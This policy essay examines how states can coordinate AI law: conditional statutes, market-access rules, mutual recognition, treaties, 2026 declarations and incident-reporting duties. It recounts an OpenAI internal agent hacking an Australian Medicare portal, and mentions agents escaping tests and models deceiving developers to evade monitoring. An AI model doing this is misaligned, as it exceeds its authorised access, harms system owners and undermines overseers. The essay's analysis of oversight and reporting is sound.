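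Members can get round this by penalising states that stay outside. In the example, joining always leaves a state 2 worse off, so a state will join if exclusion from the members' markets would leave it more than 2 worse off. Barrett's main case, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. The treaty also came to fund poorer countries' switch to substitutes, so the trade ban does not fully explain why countries joined.

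Paying a country to join also works in the example. A fifth adoption would give the four existing members a combined benefit of 4, and the fifth country would need a payment of only slightly more than 2 to join. But paying late joiners rewards delay, and a founding member might leave in the hope of being paid to return.

The example leaves out several things that matter for AI. Its states are identical, whereas the United States and China host most frontier developers. Four adopters that included neither would make the world much less safe than four that included both. The cost of adoption is also fixed at 3, but it should fall as more states join, because a country's companies lose less business to foreign rivals bound by the same rule. The benefits may not grow steadily with each new adopter. If one careless laboratory can cause a worldwide disaster, nine careful states may gain little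 until the tenth follows. Barrett treated such "weakest link" problems separately in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Finally, everyone in the example can see who has adopted the rule, and every adopter enforces it.

Conditional laws exist in other fields. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have passed the same law. Treaties often have a similar threshold. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set its threshold too high. It requires ratification by 44 named states and still has not entered into force, though it opened for signature in 1996.

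The EU, South Korea and California all gave their AI laws fixed starting dates that didn't depend on what other governments did. A conditional AI law would take effect only once enough other states had equivalent laws. It could follow the Montreal Protocol in setting two thresholds, one for the number of states and one for the share of the world's frontier developers they cover. Lawmakers would also have to name someone to decide whether a foreign law is equivalent, and say what happens if another state keeps its law but stops enforcing it.

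### Conditions on market access

A government that controls a large market can set rules without waiting for other governments. Foreign developers must then meet those rules or give up the market's customers. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU shapes products worldwide in this way.

Her argument depends on five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. And companies must find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe.

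Critics doubt that the last condition holds for AI. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026), who compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. To comply with the data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and asking for consent, and then had no financial reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. For example, it might give European customers a long risk assessment and Kenyan customers a short web page. Running two tiers is cheap because the developer has already paid for the expensive part, the model itself.

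Christoph allows one exception, which is that rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model, and the EU could then affect products elsewhere if it specified those changes early enough. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice already apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Companies that signed the code would follow it everywhere because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

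Iradukunda's argument is strongest for security and testing, and weaker for safeguards that a company can switch on or off by country. A developer that protects a model against theft to satisfy the EU also protects people elsewhere, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. Test results also apply to every copy of the model. But developers often run the filters that block dangerous requests as separate software, which they could loosen in some countries.

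A developer can also stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. In such a case, a market-access rule protects the country's own users but doesn't change the model that everyone else gets.

Anton Leicht makes a broader criticism, which Schwab and colleagues describe as an argument that middle powers can no longer constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation. In his view, extraterritorial rules on technology used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and AI is now too prominent for that. The US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, so international agreements will not bind it. Leicht also thinks middle powers' position is getting worse, since they absorb the disruption from AI and capture few of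 its gains. He recommends that they focus on how people and firms use AI within their borders.

Leicht's argument is strong when applied to a middle power acting alone. Schwab and colleagues accept that such states cannot individually write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the practical machinery around international agreements. A group of states would have more leverage. In the commentary that PYMNTS summarised, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as candidates for a common market-access rule. They want these countries to agree on a safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The ten-state example supports them on one point, which is that exclusion from a combined market hurts a developer's home country more than exclusion from a single country's market. Each member would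 still have to refuse models that its own firms want.

Some leaders now favour attaching conditions to market access. French President Emmanuel Macron said in November 2026 that accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be one such condition, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a condition of sale that would let her government cut off a model in an emergency, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. She also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms by itself.

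Trade law limits the conditions that states may set for access to their markets. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that the United States had applied the ban in a discriminatory way. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that let countries qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective. An AI rule that accepted equivalent foreign safeguards would be easier to defend than one that required other countries to copy the importer's law, although the WTO agreement that covers AI services is different from the one that covers shrimp.

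### Recognising another country's tests

If every country in a common market ran its own tests, a developer would repeat much the same work for each one. Under mutual recognition, a regulator or approved laboratory in one country tests a model and issues a certificate that the other countries accept. Small states benefit most, because few of them could test a frontier model themselves.

The best-known system is in aviation, where the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires states to accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, provided that the rules behind the certificate meet international minimum standards. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much this depends on trust. After the aircraft's second fatal crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded it before the United States did, although the US regulator had certified it. European officials then examined Boeing's changes themselves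 before letting the aircraft fly again.

AI regulators would first have to agree on what they are testing. California's law on frontier models focuses on "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in EU law, according to Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues. A certificate that a model had passed a Californian test might therefore not give EU regulators the information they need. Mutual recognition depends on comparable assessments and common terms, which the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

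The EU AI Act already allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI products for the European market. This option does not cover the general-purpose models underneath those products.

Mutual recognition can also lower standards. If ten countries accept each other's certificates, developers have a reason to go to the country with the easiest test. The other nine then accept any system that country certifies by mistake. Governments can reduce the danger by reviewing each other's testers, repeating a sample of the tests and keeping the right to suspend recognition.

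In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules and oversight met an agreed international standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions, as under Belfield's plan.

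Under this arrangement, a country that stopped supervising its laboratories would lose its certificate, and all its AI companies would lose foreign customers. Careful companies would therefore want their government to catch careless ones. The organisation would not need to inspect each laboratory, which makes the idea easier to reconcile with national sovereignty.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell whether a factory had used an uncertified model to design a machine part. The proposal works best against small countries, because if the United States or China refused certification, other states would have to give up products their own economies depend on.

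Trager and colleagues drew partly on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' measures against money laundering. It can't order a parliament to pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks treat those countries with more caution. In a 2022 review, it reported that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many were not applying the measures effectively. Outside pressure can get laws passed, but assessors must also check how regulators apply them.

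### From a signed treaty to a working authority

States that negotiate a shared text agree at the start on what each country's law should achieve. The first legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on the first day.

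A government that signs a treaty should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but its other duties begin only once it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. In the United States, ratification normally requires approval by two thirds of the Senate, so a president can sign a treaty that never takes effect there.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. That is a low threshold for an organisation of this size. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen states and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it.

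The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government must either write a new statute or show that existing law is enough. For example, parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention lets national lawmakers decide which models to test, what result counts as a failure and how large fines should be.

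Each party must also have at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and money it needs. But a ministry might give the job to a data protection office with no engineers and still report that it has complied.

Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, parties must report on what they have done. They discuss the reports at a conference of the parties, which can only make recommendations.

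The convention is also limited as a tool for governing frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties or take other measures that serve its purpose. The convention also exempts national security activities and most research and development on systems not yet in use. A state could therefore comply without making its frontier developers test whether a model can help with weapons.

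Which countries negotiate a treaty may also affect which ones join it. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the talks. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Countries that had no part in writing a treaty have less reason to spend money on carrying it out.

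### What the declarations of 2026 ask of national law

Governments produced four prominent texts on AI between September and November 2026. All four are soft law, but ministers can cite them when proposing or opposing a bill.

G20 ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) in September, at a meeting hosted by the United States in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, limit new regulation to problems that existing law can't adequately address, and consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they choose a regulatory approach. Other principles support supervised exemptions from some rules for experiments, standards based on results, and voluntary international cooperation. The ministers wanted members to make their own policies and preserve national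 sovereignty.

The press described the text as stricter than it is. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said before the meeting that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Afterwards, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* (Eastland) reported that the principles urged countries to avoid new regulators. The published text contains no such clause. It would allow a new law for frontier developers if a government could show that existing law didn't cover them. Bank and health regulators have no power over the laboratories that train the models, so a government could make that case.

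Every G20 member endorsed the principles, including China, Russia and the EU. They could all agree partly because the text commits nobody to a particular law. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models a month before the meeting and has not repealed them since. The accompanying ministerial statement supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", and the EU describes its law as risk-based. The leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their December summit in Florida.

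In the Paris Call for AI Security, which Macron launched on 9 November, governments promised to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Most countries would need to change their laws to do either properly, because whistleblowers need legal protection against dismissal and victims need a court that will hear claims against foreign companies.

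Developers of advanced models also promised to publish their models' known capabilities and risks, set up ways to interrupt the models, and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and to put non-sensitive results in a public collection. A parliament could make each of the developers' promises a legal duty, and the companies that signed would find it awkward to object.

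Nothing compels a parliament to legislate. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and mentioned no sanctions. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. The US treasury secretary attended, but attending did not commit the United States to legislate.

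Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration mainly concerns the security of AI supply chains. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm their cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence or control. In practice these policies include export controls and foreign investment screening. The signatories also said they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

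This declaration may affect national practice sooner than the others, because many of the signatories already have the laws and officials to carry it out. A customs service, for example, can start sharing names of suspected chip smugglers without a new statute. But the published aims concern who gets hold of AI technology, and a developer that protects its model perfectly against thieves could still sell a model that helps people make weapons. The signatories proposed five working groups, and the one on the security and resilience of AI could take up such questions later.

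The declaration came out of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The initiative had grown from seven founding members to 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, so most of them did not sign the declaration on the first day. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within a week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

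India, Japan and South Korea are also on LaForge and Orr's list of countries that might restrict access for American models. Their governments could join both efforts without contradiction. But a state that depends on the United States for chips has more to lose by shutting out an American developer, so a shared market-access rule would be harder to maintain.

The last of the four texts came from the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. There, António Guterres requested a multilateral framework of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help putting these into practice. The framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would not be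 a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The organisers wanted principles that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*.

The Bridgetown call would place the heaviest demands on countries with little existing capacity. Gill cited figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing statement named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

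A government could follow all four texts at once by checking which AI risks its existing law leaves uncovered, writing a short statute that fills those gaps and protects whistleblowers, enforcing its export controls and using internationally agreed tests. But none of the texts sets a deadline for a particular law or names anyone to check whether it has passed, so a government that wanted to do very little could cite them too.

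### A precedent that made national laws compulsory

The UN Security Council went much further in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws to stop terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically, and control their export and movement across borders. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties applied without each state having to ratify them.

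The resolution left the wording of the laws to each state. It gave governments six months to submit a first report and created a committee of Council members to examine the reports. The committee's experts record each state's measures in a standard table, including whether the state has banned the transport of biological weapons and what the penalty is. States that lack lawyers or equipment can ask for help, and the committee passes their requests to governments and organisations that might provide it.

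States were slow to comply. In April 2006, well after the deadline, 129 states had sent a first report and 62 had not. The number of reporting states reached 176 in 2016 and 185 in 2022, leaving eight that had never reported. The committee also found in 2011 that about 140 states had laws against the spread of these weapons, up from 65 in 2006.

These figures show that a compulsory duty, a deadline and a permanent committee can get many parliaments to act, though it took years. They are weaker evidence of improved safety, because the committee relies largely on what governments report and publish, and its records may include laws that no inspectors enforce. The committee also cannot punish a state that ignores it, and the Council has not imposed sanctions on states merely for lacking laws or reporting late.

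The resolution passed because the Council's permanent members all wanted to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, and because it did not restrict their own arsenals. Investigators had recently exposed the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries. Some governments still objected that a council of fifteen members should not legislate for the whole world.

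A similar resolution on AI would be most likely to pass if its aim were equally narrow. The Council might, for example, require every state to criminalise the theft of frontier models or their use in attacks on hospitals and power grids. The United States and China could both support that without accepting limits on their own developers. But a duty to test models before release would restrict companies in both countries, and either government could veto it.

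## How incident reports travel from companies to governments and between governments

A government can warn other countries only about incidents it knows of. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the company running the agent usually has the best record of what happened because it keeps the logs, and the system's owner may not have noticed the break-in. Even two presidents with a direct line to each other therefore can't use it to share a warning until the company reports the incident to one of their governments.

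Public collections of incidents can only partly replace company reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. But the database relies heavily on press coverage, and journalists can't write about a break-in that neither the company nor the victim has disclosed.

### The four elements of a reporting duty

A law that makes companies report serious incidents has to specify who receives the report, which events trigger it, when it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't send it. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company that suffers a breach of personal data must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and the authority can fine companies that don't.

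If the law leaves out any one element, a company can avoid the duty to report. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital's server. If the law names no recipient, the developer may send its report to a general inbox that nobody reads over the weekend. If the law doesn't define a serious incident, the developer's lawyers can decide that copying files doesn't count. Without a deadline, the developer can say for months that it is still investigating. If there is no penalty for failing to report, a company that fears bad publicity has little reason to do so.

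Schwab and colleagues apply this test strictly, counting phrases such as "without undue delay" as no deadline because nobody can say on which day a company has broken the rule. This is a little too strict, since a regulator could still use such wording against a developer that waited three months, though it would have a much weaker case against one that waited two weeks.

### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions and in California

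Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions and found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Six set a specific deadline, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

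Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no duty at all. Canada has a body that evaluates AI models and the Emirates have a financial supervisor, so both already have an institution that could receive reports.

Only nine of the 27 provisions in the sample address the companies that develop AI. Three of the nine are binding and in force, all in EU law, so no other jurisdiction in the sample has a binding rule in force that makes developers report serious incidents. Elsewhere the duties fall mainly on banks, online platforms, suppliers and public bodies. Some Japanese and Brazilian rules have one public body report to another, which produces a record but doesn't hold a developer to account.

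Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires incident reports to go to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Companies that signed it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

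California's SB 53, which is outside the sample, contains all four elements. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act will set a normal deadline of 72 hours.

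California's law is weak because it defines reportable incidents too narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break into dozens of companies without meeting any of these criteria.

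### Purpose-built and borrowed channels

The EU built its reporting channel specifically for AI. India, Israel and South Korea mostly send AI incident reports through systems they already run for other purposes.

In India, the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations since 2022 to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Its newer guidance includes AI-assisted exploitation among these incidents. Under voluntary guidelines for Korea's financial sector, firms should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident threatens the wider financial system, or if they fear one may occur. Firms send these reports through the existing system for financial incidents. The guidelines set no fixed deadline or penalty.

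An existing reporting channel borrowed from another field can start working quickly and may work better than a new one. Schwab and colleagues note that mature rules on financial resilience require firms to group incidents to look for a common cause. None of the AI provisions in their sample require this.

When an existing reporting channel is used for AI incidents, it usually keeps its old criteria for filing a report, which an AI incident may not meet. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by changing the criteria for its existing channel. It tells financial institutions to file a report when they suspect wrongdoing involving generative AI or deepfakes, so officials can later pick out the reports that concern AI.

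Reporting channels borrowed from other fields also tend to collect reports from the organisation that was attacked. This works for ransomware, where the victim is the first to know, but it works badly when a developer's AI agent has broken into an organisation's systems without leaving obvious damage, because the victim may not notice.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government institute. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which includes a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that this was an internal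 agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a routine check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

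OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was still deeply disappointed by the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the break-in.

The table applies three existing rules to these facts. For the Indian rule, it assumes that the portal belonged to an Indian agency.

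| Rule | Would the breach trigger it? | When the clock starts | Report due | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | When the developer discovers the incident | 27 August, if triggered | California's Office of Emergency Services |
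| India's six-hour cyber rule | Yes, as unauthorised access to a computer system | When an organisation notices the incident or hears of it | Evening of 11 September, counting from when staff saw the email | CERT-In |

EU law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident, for two reasons. The agent read program files and created a small test file, which OpenAI could argue was not a "serious" breach. The AI Act's duties also apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and this agent was internal. India's rule has the clearest trigger and the shortest deadline, but in practice it depends on the attacked organisation to report, and that organisation knew nothing until OpenAI emailed it. Australia's own data breach law would not have helped either, because it covers personal information.

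None of the three rules would have required anyone to tell the Australian government, even if a European or Californian official had received a report on time. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. Lawmakers could fix this by also requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agent has entered and a named authority in the owner's country.

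Of the 83 days, OpenAI took up to 54 to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A shorter deadline that began at discovery would have reduced only the second period, and such deadlines give companies a reason not to search thoroughly for breaches. A stricter law could require developers to check their agents' logs at regular intervals, or count the deadline from the day a careful company would have noticed the breach. The nine days lost inside the Australian government were a separate failure. A single contact point with staff on duty might have prevented most of that delay.

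The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reported that it had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A break-in like this would be more dangerous between rival countries. If an American company's agent entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could correct the mistake by calling early, but with a delay like OpenAI's, they might not learn of the break-in for nearly three months.

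The United States and China had been discussing an emergency line for AI since 2023. American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

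On 25 September, after a summit at the White House, the United States announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", so the channel did not signal new limits on American developers.

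The governments did not say publicly what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

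Before either threshold matters, companies have to report to their own governments. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring this. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, objected that frontier companies in the two countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and signatories to the White House accord aren't asked to report them to a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive such reports. It is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

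China's government has wide powers over technology companies but spreads them across several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Lee and Hedlin point out that many of the best-qualified people work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. Chinese network operators do have a general duty to report cyber incidents, and since November 2025 they have had to report the more serious ones within hours. Like India's rule, this relies on reports from the operator whose network is attacked, so it won't produce a report when a Chinese developer's agent breaks into a foreign system unnoticed.

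The US and Chinese governments kept talking in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

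Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to the official Xinhua agency, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It remains unclear whether the incident channel is operating.

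Rivalry may limit what the channel can achieve even once it is staffed. An alert can reveal what a country's newest models can do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That is a reason to keep the channel narrow, since a country can admit that an agent escaped without agreeing to build weaker agents.

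### A common format for reports

When two governments describe the same incident differently, neither can easily tell whether it has seen the problem before. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to deal with this. Its 29 items cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. It treats seven of them as mandatory and lets countries adapt the rest to their own rules. The framework is voluntary, so it can make reports comparable but doesn't require companies to file them.

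Most countries are not yet at the stage where the format would matter. The World Internet Conference's assessment found that only 7 of 24 had stable arrangements for cross-border notification and joint exercises. It based this rating on membership of emergency response networks, information-sharing agreements that cover AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises with an AI scenario. Some of that evidence shows only that a country could pass on a warning, so fewer than seven may actually do so in time.

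Exercises are an inexpensive way to test how quickly incident reports reach decision-makers. In April 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a multinational exercise called Polaris II, which tested how information and staff would move between countries during a disease outbreak. In a similar exercise for AI, a foreign developer could email an incident report to a public inbox, and officials could measure how long it took to reach a minister.

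### The precedent in public health

The International Health Regulations show how governments can make it a legal duty to warn each other about emergencies. Countries rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China was slow to disclose the SARS outbreak, and the rules have bound 196 countries. Each has a national focal point, an office the WHO can reach at any hour.

National officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours. They decide whether it matters to other countries by answering four questions: is the public health impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must also notify the WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the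 answers.

An AI version of this test could catch events that California's law misses. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it would have met the threshold of two yes answers because it was unusual and the same kind of agent could do the same in other countries. Cyprus Mail quoted OpenAI as saying that its models' activity had involved several Australian government websites.

The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial information, such as press reports, and ask a government to confirm it. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. No international body has a comparable right to question a government about an AI incident.

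Countries have still often reported late. The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but Guinea did not notify the WHO until March 2014. Much of that time passed before doctors identified the disease, just as most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI found the breach. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, China was late to share information about cases that had already been found. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit.

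The WHO cannot fine a country for reporting late, and a country that reports promptly may face restrictions from other countries. South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and their government told the WHO. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, even though the variant was already circulating elsewhere. A government thinking of reporting an AI incident might similarly fear that others would ban its companies' models. States that agree to exchange warnings could promise not to impose such bans solely because of a report, but the health regulations already discourage unnecessary travel restrictions and did not prevent those imposed over Omicron.

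### Near misses, penalties and trade secrets

A near miss can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

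No jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample has a binding duty to report near misses with AI. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but a developer has to report one to the AI Office only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe it seriously undermines its own safety case for the model. The developer who sees the evidence therefore also decides whether it matters. Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector leave less to the firm's judgement, because they call for a report whenever there is concern about a possible incident.

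After a 1974 crash, American aviation authorities set up a system in which crews report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator waives penalties for people who report unintentional violations within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. India's AI guidelines similarly propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty, and an Indian committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach".

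The aviation model may not transfer completely to AI developers. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, so a waiver removes much of the risk of reporting. An AI company also fears lawsuits, bad publicity and a delayed release, which a waiver of fines would not prevent. A waiver could also let a reckless developer escape punishment by reporting every accident.

Lawmakers can reduce that danger by waiving fines for near misses that companies report on time, while keeping fines for concealment and serious harm and leaving victims free to sue. The fine for concealment has to be large enough to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, which might consider the fine cheaper than the publicity.

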